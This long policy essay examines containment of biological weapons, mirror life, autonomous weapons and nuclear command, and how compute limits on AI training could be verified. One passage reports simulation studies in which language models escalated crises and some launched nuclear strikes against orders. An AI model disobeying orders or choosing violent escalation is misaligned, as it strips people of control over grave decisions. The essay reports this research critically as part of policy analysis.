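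Proving that a biological attack caused an outbreak has always been difficult. In 1763 British personnel at Fort Pitt, now Pittsburgh, tried to infect Indigenous people with smallpox using items from a smallpox hospital. Letters prove the intent, but historians still can't say whether the attempt caused the outbreaks that followed. Modern genetics helps, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense judges, in a paper summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who was responsible for an attack. The commission warns that AI could be used to design agents that existing methods can't trace, but it also expects AI to improve those methods.

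Tracing the origin of an outbreak requires the cooperation of the country where it began. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that might become international emergencies. But the WHO cannot enter a country without permission, and UN experts investigating an alleged attack also depend on access. One uncooperative government can therefore keep the origin of a disease uncertain for years. This also hurts innocent governments, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a state is hiding records out of embarrassment or to conceal a weapon.

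### Defences that reduce the damage

Vaccines, detectors, protective equipment and prepared hospitals limit the harm whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Gronvall calls DNA screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These defences are the only measures a country can put in place without anyone else's agreement. If a neighbour neglects its hospitals, a disease has more time to spread and change, but the defences still protect the country that built them.

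The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. Some 32,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. But anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, and doctors already had drugs for it. A new contagious virus would be much harder to stop, because a vaccine takes months to develop and produce. Biberman points out that genetic weapons could take countless forms, which is a reason not to stockpile a remedy for each. Good masks and cleaner indoor air avoid much of this problem, because they protect people from many airborne infections before anyone has identified them.

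Most of this depends on national budgets, and no treaty requires a minimum. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges members to help a state endangered by a violation, but that help arrives after the attack.

### Mirror life

Scientists are trying to prevent one capability, the creation of mirror life, before anybody has it. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. No such organism exists, but chemists have made individual mirror molecules for decades, and some are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

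In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to work on creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report on the danger, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to infect it. If it escaped, it could spread among people, animals and plants. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the 38 had regarded making such an organism as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

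A mirror bacterium might do less harm than the worst predictions suggest, because it would find fewer nutrients it could digest. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (KZ24 News, 2026), British government advisers have noted that its reversed structure might also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Nobody can settle this by experiment without making the organism. The case for restraint depends on how bad the outcome might be and how little the world would lose from a ban on the complete organism, which would still allow the useful molecules.

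The scientists estimated in 2024 that mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisers concluded that the ability to make it was growing because laboratories had already built several of its basic parts, BBC Science Focus reports. Other biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from scratch. If they succeed, that would remove another obstacle to making mirror life.

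So far, restraint in mirror-life research is voluntary. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Britain's main research funder, UKRI, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. For the medium term, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends negotiating an international code of conduct and securing voluntary commitments from scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria. It thinks these steps could help prepare for stronger government action, but that regulating the key enabling technologies will need more discussion. In July 2026, RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life. Specialists who met in Singapore that September were still debating how to restrict the work.

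The hardest detail to settle is where research toward mirror bacteria should stop. A ban on making the finished organism is easy to state, but most of the dangerous knowledge will already exist by the time a laboratory is close to breaking it. A ban on the earlier steps would protect better but would also restrict drug research. The BWC already forbids making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but a scientist who made one out of curiosity would not violate it.

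Mirror life is a favourable case for restraint. No company sells it, no army is known to want it, and the leading researchers themselves warned of the danger. Few laboratories could attempt it, so funders can still have real influence by refusing to pay for the work. That influence will weaken as the parts become cheaper, and a single government willing to fund the work could end the moratorium for everyone.

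## Rules for the use of AI by armed forces

Armed forces already use AI to find targets and steer weapons, so it is too late to prevent military AI in the way that scientists can still try to prevent the first mirror organism. Much of the software also comes from civilian work that no government wants to stop. Most proposals therefore limit what armed forces may do with AI but leave people free to build it. Of the four aims of containment, they mainly pursue "no use", although some would also ban the possession of particular weapons. Nearly all assume that a human should stay in control of an attack, but governments have not agreed on what that requires.

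### Human control in three weapons

Diplomats and campaigners often call the standard "meaningful human control", but no treaty defines it. A reasonable definition is that the person responsible for an attack knows enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful, and can control the weapon accordingly, for example by limiting what it can hit, where and for how long, or by stopping it. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

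The draft that experts discussed in Geneva in 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. That wording lets the amount of control vary with the weapon and its surroundings. Three examples show why a fixed requirement would work badly.

Many warships carry a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. A missile flying near the speed of sound covers the last two kilometres in about seven seconds, so the crew put the gun into automatic mode and its software controls when it fires. Nobody approves each shot, but the sailors still have a good deal of control. They can switch the gun on and off, and it fires only at fast objects approaching the ship. A rule that required approval for every shot would ban a weapon that navies have relied on for more than four decades. The risk also depends on where the gun is used, because the same gun in automatic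 mode beside a busy airport could endanger passenger planes.

The second example is an attack drone. Its operator selects a lorry on a screen, enemy jamming then cuts the radio link, and software keeps the camera on the lorry until the drone hits it. If the link fails 500 metres from the lorry, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour arrives 18 seconds later, and little is likely to change in that time. If it fails ten kilometres away, the drone flies alone for six minutes, and an ambulance may have parked beside the lorry by the time it arrives. No human control remains if the drone loses sight of the lorry and attacks a similar-looking vehicle, because no person chose that target.

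Software that proposes targets usually falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system because an officer approves each target. But approval adds little safety if the officer has no time or information to disagree. In March 2003, an American air defence system near the Iraqi border misclassified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its crew had about a minute to respond, and they fired, killing the two airmen on board. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom a program had marked as a militant. The Israeli army replied that its analysts must examine every target independently.

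The number of strikes alone doesn't show whether people are checking targets properly. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* relays a *Guardian* report that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. Forty-two officers working eight hours each could have spent 20 minutes on each target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before. A better measure is how often reviewers catch mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong and hurried officers noticed ten of these, the army would carry out 90 wrongful attacks, each with human approval. A useful rule would therefore have to cover the time and evidence officers get, as well as require their approval.

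The American military may be moving further from individual approval. Its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, citing a Bloomberg report. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a person is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The doctrine and the official's statement can both be true, because the doctrine's passages on AI concern the future. Monitoring is probably enough for the ship's gun, but a person watching hundreds of attacks on land could stop very few of them in time.

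### Why some bans held

In their CNAS study, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue that the success of arms control depends on whether it is desirable and feasible. A limit is desirable if states find the weapon more horrible than useful. It is feasible if it is clear what is forbidden, armies can comply in battle, rivals can verify that they do, and only a few states need to agree. Usefulness matters most, and many successful bans cover weapons that armies could easily do without. Chemical weapons are a partial exception. Forcing enemy troops to fight in gas masks is useful, but most states have given up gas because they dislike the suffering it causes and fear that the enemy would use it too.

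The ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, meets most of these conditions. The injury seemed unusually cruel, the rule is simple, and armies gave up little because temporary dazzling remains legal. Scharre and Lamberth recommend that rules for new technologies also focus on a weapon's purpose, because rules about technical details soon go out of date. In 1899, for example, states banned projectiles filled with poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. The laser ban has been easy to keep, however, because no army has badly needed the weapon.

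Limits on bombing from the air failed. In 1907 states agreed not to bombard undefended towns by any means, a rule that made sense for an army that could march into such a town instead. But bombers could fly over defences, and nearly every large town had factories or railways that an enemy wanted to destroy. At the start of the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities for fear that Britain would reply in kind, but this fear did not protect Warsaw, because Poland could not bomb Berlin. His restraint towards British cities ended after German aircraft hit central London by mistake in 1940.

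Even willing crews could not have kept to precise limits. They flew at night to survive, and a British study in 1941 found that only one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on bombers might have worked better than a rule about targets. It would have been simpler to follow, but states that expected a major war had little apparent reason to accept it.

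Autonomous weapons resemble bombers more than lasers in most of these respects:

| Condition | Blinding lasers | Bombing of cities | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low, as dazzling remains legal | High | High, especially where radio links fail |
| Main objection | A cruel injury | Deaths of civilians | Software deciding whom to kill, and mistakes |
| Clear line | Yes | No, since some targets were lawful | Not yet |
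| Can armies comply in battle? | Easily | Often not | Only by losing some attacks to jamming |
| Can rivals see a breach? | Probably, from the injuries | Yes | Rarely |
| States that must agree | Few makers | A few air powers | Many, and armed groups can copy them |

Much like those bomber crews, a commander whose drones lose contact must either follow the rule and waste the attack or continue with less control.

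A narrower ban might have better prospects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to prohibit two types of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The first type is too unpredictable for its user to anticipate what it will do. Armies also dislike unpredictable weapons, so they would lose little by giving them up, but they would argue about how much unpredictability is too much. The second type targets people directly. Banning it would be a clear rule, but armies would give up more, because infantry are among the main targets of small drones.

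### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 members decide by consensus. At the previous review conference, in 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Forty countries wanted new law at the time.

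By September 2026 the campaign had grown. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of negotiations. A group of government experts settled on elements of a possible agreement, including a description of these weapons and a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, complains that the United States, Russia and others weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, or whether their behaviour should be predictable and traceable.

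On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In 2023, 164 states supported a resolution on these weapons, but Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023) shows that it mainly expressed concern and asked for a report. The newer resolution therefore demands more and has almost as much support.

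When the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state backed Russia. Delegates then did most of their work behind closed doors. One draft proposed negotiations on a framework that would restate how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and might later add rules. States that disliked the draft could let Russia take the blame. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that a diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but that the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, insisted that "nobody's innocent".

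In a compromise reached early on 21 November, members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Government experts will continue their work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, though any member can still block it.

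The main positions differ as follows:

- The United States wants guidelines without legal force and proposed taking five years to write them. Diplomats nonetheless told the *Guardian* that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for a compromise.
- Russia says that existing humanitarian law already regulates these weapons, according to The Insider.
- Israel opposes binding rules and voted against the October resolution.
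- China abstained in October. It says that it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured", as Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports. In 2021 it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, which would let it develop and store them.
- About 100 states want a treaty soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.
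- The ICRC wants its prohibitions in a binding instrument and advocated finishing within a year.

Reports differ on what France and Germany wanted. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists both among the countries seeking a strict timetable for binding rules, while the *Guardian* lists them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have supported negotiations in principle but accepted less in Geneva, which would make the majority for a treaty weaker than the vote suggests.

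Armies are moving ahead before the result is known. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal Pentagon memo in early December set deadlines for organising the planned command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. By 2028 American forces may have new units and contracts that depend on the weapons under discussion.

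### A treaty without the main producers

States that want a treaty could pursue one outside the CCW. One option is the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by a vote. The other option is a separate conference for willing governments.

The landmine treaty came out of such a conference. In 1996, CCW members agreed to only modest limits on mines, so Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban on antipersonnel mines. They signed it in December 1997. More than 160 states joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million stored mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. Even so, the open trade in these mines nearly ended, and the United States followed parts of the ban for years without joining.

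The landmine ban proved weakest where states feared invasion. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Ukraine, a member of the treaty, accepted American mines in 2024 and later said it was suspending its obligations. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban can count as a success if the states that make or use the weapon have not joined. That standard is too strict for landmines, since people in many countries are safer because their governments gave up the mines. It is much better suited to judging an agreement meant to prevent a weapon's use in a war between major powers.

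A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably achieve less than the mine ban if the same powers stayed outside. Inspectors can count mines as soldiers blow them up, but they have no comparable way to confirm that software has been destroyed. American allies that joined the treaty would also need to know whether they could fight beside American units that use the banned weapons. The treaty could still stop its members from buying such weapons and make exports harder, so it would do more to limit their spread than their use by Russia or the United States.

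Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has had little or no effect on whether states keep it, although campaigners consider binding force essential. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War and have kept informal rules on exports. A treaty may still be worth the effort because it can oblige members to change their own laws and is harder to abandon quietly. But a treaty that only restates humanitarian law would restrain armies less than a voluntary rule that they followed.

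### Declarations and nuclear command

Informal agreements are quicker to negotiate and easier to revise when the technology changes. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, considers them the more realistic choice for most military AI, though she accepts that states can easily ignore them and that few allow compliance to be checked. The best-known example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States issued in February 2023 as a list of good practices for others to adopt. More than 50 states have endorsed a revised version. About 60 supported a similar text at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States declined to sign.

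States should find it easier to agree to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, the line between what is allowed and what is banned is fairly clear, and few leaders want to hand over that decision. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which could order a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the leadership, left the last step to officers in a bunker.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The official Chinese summary repeated the point, but it was unclear whether any talks would follow, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted. The statement is a political commitment by two of the nine nuclear-armed states,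 and it created no means of verifying that either complies.

Two years later Trump and Xi discussed a broader commitment in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a vaguer account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

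Bessent's two phrases would also have different effects, because a rule for all military decisions would cover the drone that loses its link, while a rule for major actions might not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. Russia is not part of the arrangement. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued on the same day promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

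Requiring a human to make the launch decision does not settle what information that person receives beforehand. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning from Soviet satellites was false. An officer who sees only an AI system's summary of such a warning may have less reason to doubt it. The first version of the American declaration addressed this with a clause calling for human involvement in actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. The revised version omitted the clause.

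Armed forces have practical reasons to use AI in this chain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes American plans to use AI to organise information for commanders across all the services, under a strategy that is also connected to the nuclear command network. It also reviews experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In one, all five models tended to escalate, and most of them, on rare occasions, chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. These simulations give good reason to keep such models away from launch authority, but they can't show how often a model would mislead a trained officer who had other sources of information.

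Péczeli also proposes that states commit to refrain from cyber operations against one another's nuclear command systems. A government that finds an intruder in those systems during a crisis may fear losing its weapons and use them early. She concedes that outsiders would struggle to verify compliance, and that enforcement would rely on the threat of a response in kind.

### Checking who made the decision

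Inspectors could verify many nuclear agreements by measuring something physical. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No similar measurement can show whether a drone needs a person's approval, because that may be a single software setting, which an army can change after the inspectors leave. Researchers who examine the internals of AI systems to find out what they have learned can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

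Even the use of autonomous weapons is hard to observe, as the wars of 2026 show. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls them "already a reality". AFP reports that Russia has apparently used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine, with deadly effect. But IBTimes UK cites experts who see no evidence yet that anyone has used a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and CNA says that activists know of some uses but no widespread deployment. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since people differ on whether a drone counts as autonomous if it only finishes an attack on a chosen lorry. Much of it comes from a lack of evidence, and Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how much people were involved in a particular attack.

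Wreckage provides little evidence of whether a person or software chose a drone's target. Ukrainian investigators have found commercial processors suited to AI in Russian drones, but these only suggest what the drones could do. The absence of a radio signal does not prove that a drone is acting autonomously either, because both sides in Ukraine also steer drones through long optical cables, which emit no radio signal.

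A more promising remedy is to make armies keep records. A control station could log the evidence an officer saw, how long the officer took to decide, the decision and the software version. To protect secrets, the army could keep the log and publish only its digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. Investigators could then ask for the records of a disputed attack. They would learn a lot about attacks that used target-proposing software, because they could easily spot an officer who approved 1,000 targets in a row at 20 seconds each. They would learn less about the drone that lost its link, because data from its last minutes would never reach the control station and the impact would probably destroy any copy on board.

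Records are also useful only if the army creates them honestly and the government is willing to release them. According to NDTV, the Pentagon opened an investigation in 2026 into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. Whether or not AI played a part, the investigators work for the department that carried out the strike. A treaty could require states to share such findings with an outside body, but the United States and Russia refused even a mention of traceability in the experts' report. Until they change their position, logs will mostly help commanders, courts and legislatures supervise their own forces.

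## Limits on building the most capable AI systems

Building the most capable AI systems takes warehouses full of machinery, which is much easier to find than the software that lets a drone choose its target. Many proposals therefore limit the making of general systems rather than individual weapons. A general system can write code, answer questions about biology or plan an operation on request. Of the four aims of containment, these limits mainly serve the aim of limited damage, by restricting how capable systems become. They can also serve the aim of no spread if they keep new developers from catching up.

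### Why proposals target compute

Developers make such a system in a training run, in which thousands of chips repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They measure the processing this takes, called compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and typically achieves about 40% of that in training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would keep about 32,000 H100s busy for 90 days. The chips and their cooling would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes.

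Computing power is the most promising choke point in AI, and many writers compare it with the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. It depends on chips, which are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. The other ingredients of AI are harder to control, because people can copy data and code, and researchers take their ideas with them when they change jobs.

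| Feature | Weapons-grade uranium or plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Several states, each with its own plants | A few companies that depend on one another |
| Civilian use | Very little | Very wide, from web search to drug design |
| Amount needed | Physics sets it within narrow limits | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Signs of use | Radiation and stray particles | Heat and power use, as in any data centre |
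| Useful life | Practically unlimited | A few years for the most demanding work |
| After use | The explosion consumes it | The chips can train another model |

Chips are easier to control than fissile material in two respects. Their production is more concentrated, and a country that loses access to new ones falls behind within a few years. But a nuclear weapon contains its fissile material, so whoever guards the material also controls the weapon. Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because a finished AI model is a file that no longer depends on the chips that trained it.

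*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is hard to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because researchers can learn which nuclear policies would not work for AI. For example, inspectors can judge uranium by its enrichment, but they cannot tell from a chip whether it is training a banned model or recommending films.

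### One agreement, step by step

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a demanding but limited agreement between the United States and China. Each would announce in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. An unannounced run of that size would be a violation. The agreement would protect both countries from surprise without capping what either could build.

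The two countries would begin by declaring their chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could start checking these declarations immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to see that none leave. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because developers can spread a training run over several sites.

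Next, companies would declare their large training runs. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and owners of big computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would receive a narrow part of these records and compare it with the chip inventories.

The comparison is a form of bookkeeping, like that used in nuclear safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a country declares 100,000 H100s, which provide 9 million chip-days of work every 90 days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. If the secretariat can account for 90% of the work, the remaining 0.9 million chip-days are too few for a secret run that quarter, but a year's worth would be enough. If the country has a million chips, the same 10% is enough for three secret runs in a single quarter. The checks therefore have to become more precise as countries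 acquire more chips.

If the figures didn't add up, the secretariat could ask to visit a site under managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see. It would have to move quickly, because a training run that takes 90 days on 32,000 chips takes 30 days on 96,000, and Daley points out that discovering a run after somebody has trained and copied the model is too late to give any warning.

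The two governments would also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley suggests graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. Neither would remove a finished model from the country that made it, so the penalties have to deter the training run or stop it before it is complete.

### What could catch a cheat

Tracking AI chips works only if inspectors know what the chips did and whether there are others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four claims. A state must show that it made its models in the way it declared, that those models meet the agreed rules, that it has accounted for all work at its known data centres, and that it has no hidden ones. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever claim is hardest to check, so good monitoring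 of known data centres achieves little if the state can easily hide another.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, which they consider largely independent of one another. The table gives their main features.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Condition today |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which programs, models and data a chip has used | Some versions are common, but a state could probably defeat them, and insecure chips may need replacing |
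| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips, but nobody has tested the whole method against a determined state |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | More computing than the state declared | Needs new methods, sensors and data centres that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Ready to use, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
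| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Ready to use, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | In use already, but hard for others to confirm |

Inspectors could check a declared run by repeating small parts of it to see whether the results match. Suppose a company divides its record of a run into 10,000 segments and has falsified 200 of them. If inspectors repeat 100 segments at random, they have about an 87% chance of hitting at least one false segment, using 1% of the computing used in the original run. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted to keep the model from being stolen, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool such tests is an unsolved problem.

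Some other methods are simpler. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside, fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to join a large training run. They think this would require only small changes to existing technology. Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places could also help prove where it is. A chip that replies within four milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. But if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, another device could answer in its place.

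The three layers that rely on people are available sooner, but they are not fully independent. If they were, and each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 66%. But a government could lower all three chances at once by picking a small, loyal staff and isolating them at one site.

Both research teams are optimistic about what states could eventually achieve, but they acknowledge that states can't do all of it yet. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of their methods needed years of research, though states could often use inspectors with physical access instead. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until the necessary research succeeds. Their study covers only work that uses thousands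 of chips for several months, and they acknowledge that a powerful model might be dangerous even when run on far fewer.

### A stricter treaty

An agreement that only gives warning would be too weak for people who think the most advanced systems might escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards systems much more intelligent than people until somebody knows how to build them safely, which could take decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that such systems could cause human extinction.

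The draft agreement prohibits any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the arrangement, and incentives or sanctions would encourage other countries to join. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or the checks less reliable.

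The limit is as low as 16 chips because small groups of chips could be secretly linked. Sixteen H100s running for a year at the usual efficiency perform about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so five linked groups of that size could reach the banned amount in a year. Anyone cheating on a ban is likely to spread the work across many sites, which is also the reason Scher and Thiergart give for monitoring even fairly small data centres.

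The draft fits its aim better than a higher limit would, but it requires much more from governments. Daley's agreement lets both countries continue developing AI, so they need only agree that surprise is dangerous. Under the draft, governments would have to agree that progress itself is dangerous and enforce limits on universities and companies everywhere. Scher and colleagues admit that the draft would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaks of secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will does not exist.

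### How a threshold ages

A limit on compute only indirectly limits what a system can do, because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of the same quality with fewer operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a result that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will need 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>3</sup>, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, after three years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will need about 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

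Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models is falling. In 2024, researchers associated with Epoch AI estimated that it had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to fourteen months. That is close to a threefold improvement per year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to fivefold. Sixfold is slightly above that range. The table shows how much the rate matters to an inspector.

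| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 32,000 |
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5,500 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,200 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 150 |

At the price in the draft treaty, a cluster of 32,000 H100s costs about $1 billion, while 150 cost less than $5 million. Governments could lower the compute threshold every year as existing capabilities come to require less compute, but they would then have to inspect many more companies and universities, most of them doing harmless work. If they kept the threshold fixed, they would still delay whatever requires the most compute at any given time, but older capabilities would fall below it.

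Even the strict limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would quickly become less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its R1 model. If the computation needed to train a model of the same quality fell threefold a year, such a model would fit under the limit after about 15 months. If it fell sixfold a year, that would take about nine months. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms. But this research leaves fewer physical traces than a training run, and a scientist can do some of it with pen and paper, so inspectors would have to depend mostly on interviews and whistleblowers.

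### Finished models and the compute to run them

A new treaty could ban further training on the scale of existing open-weight models, but it could not recall the models already released. DeepSeek has published R1's parameters, and OpenAI has published those of gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train by the same estimates.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged behind the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the gap stays that small, a dangerous ability that first appears in a company's guarded system will soon be available to everyone. A treaty would therefore have to cover publication as well as training, and governments whose companies compete by giving their models away would have to be persuaded to agree to it.

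Theft has a similar effect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100 chips have enough memory to run it, so even under the draft treaty a thief could use the model without having to keep the chips at a monitored site. A country that obeys every rule on training may still arm its rivals if it guards a powerful model badly.

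Users can also get more out of an existing model by giving it more compute for each task, so that it can try several approaches and check its work. Daley notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. A limit on training would not cover these gains, and one on compute at the time of use would have to cover the ordinary business of every company that runs AI for customers.

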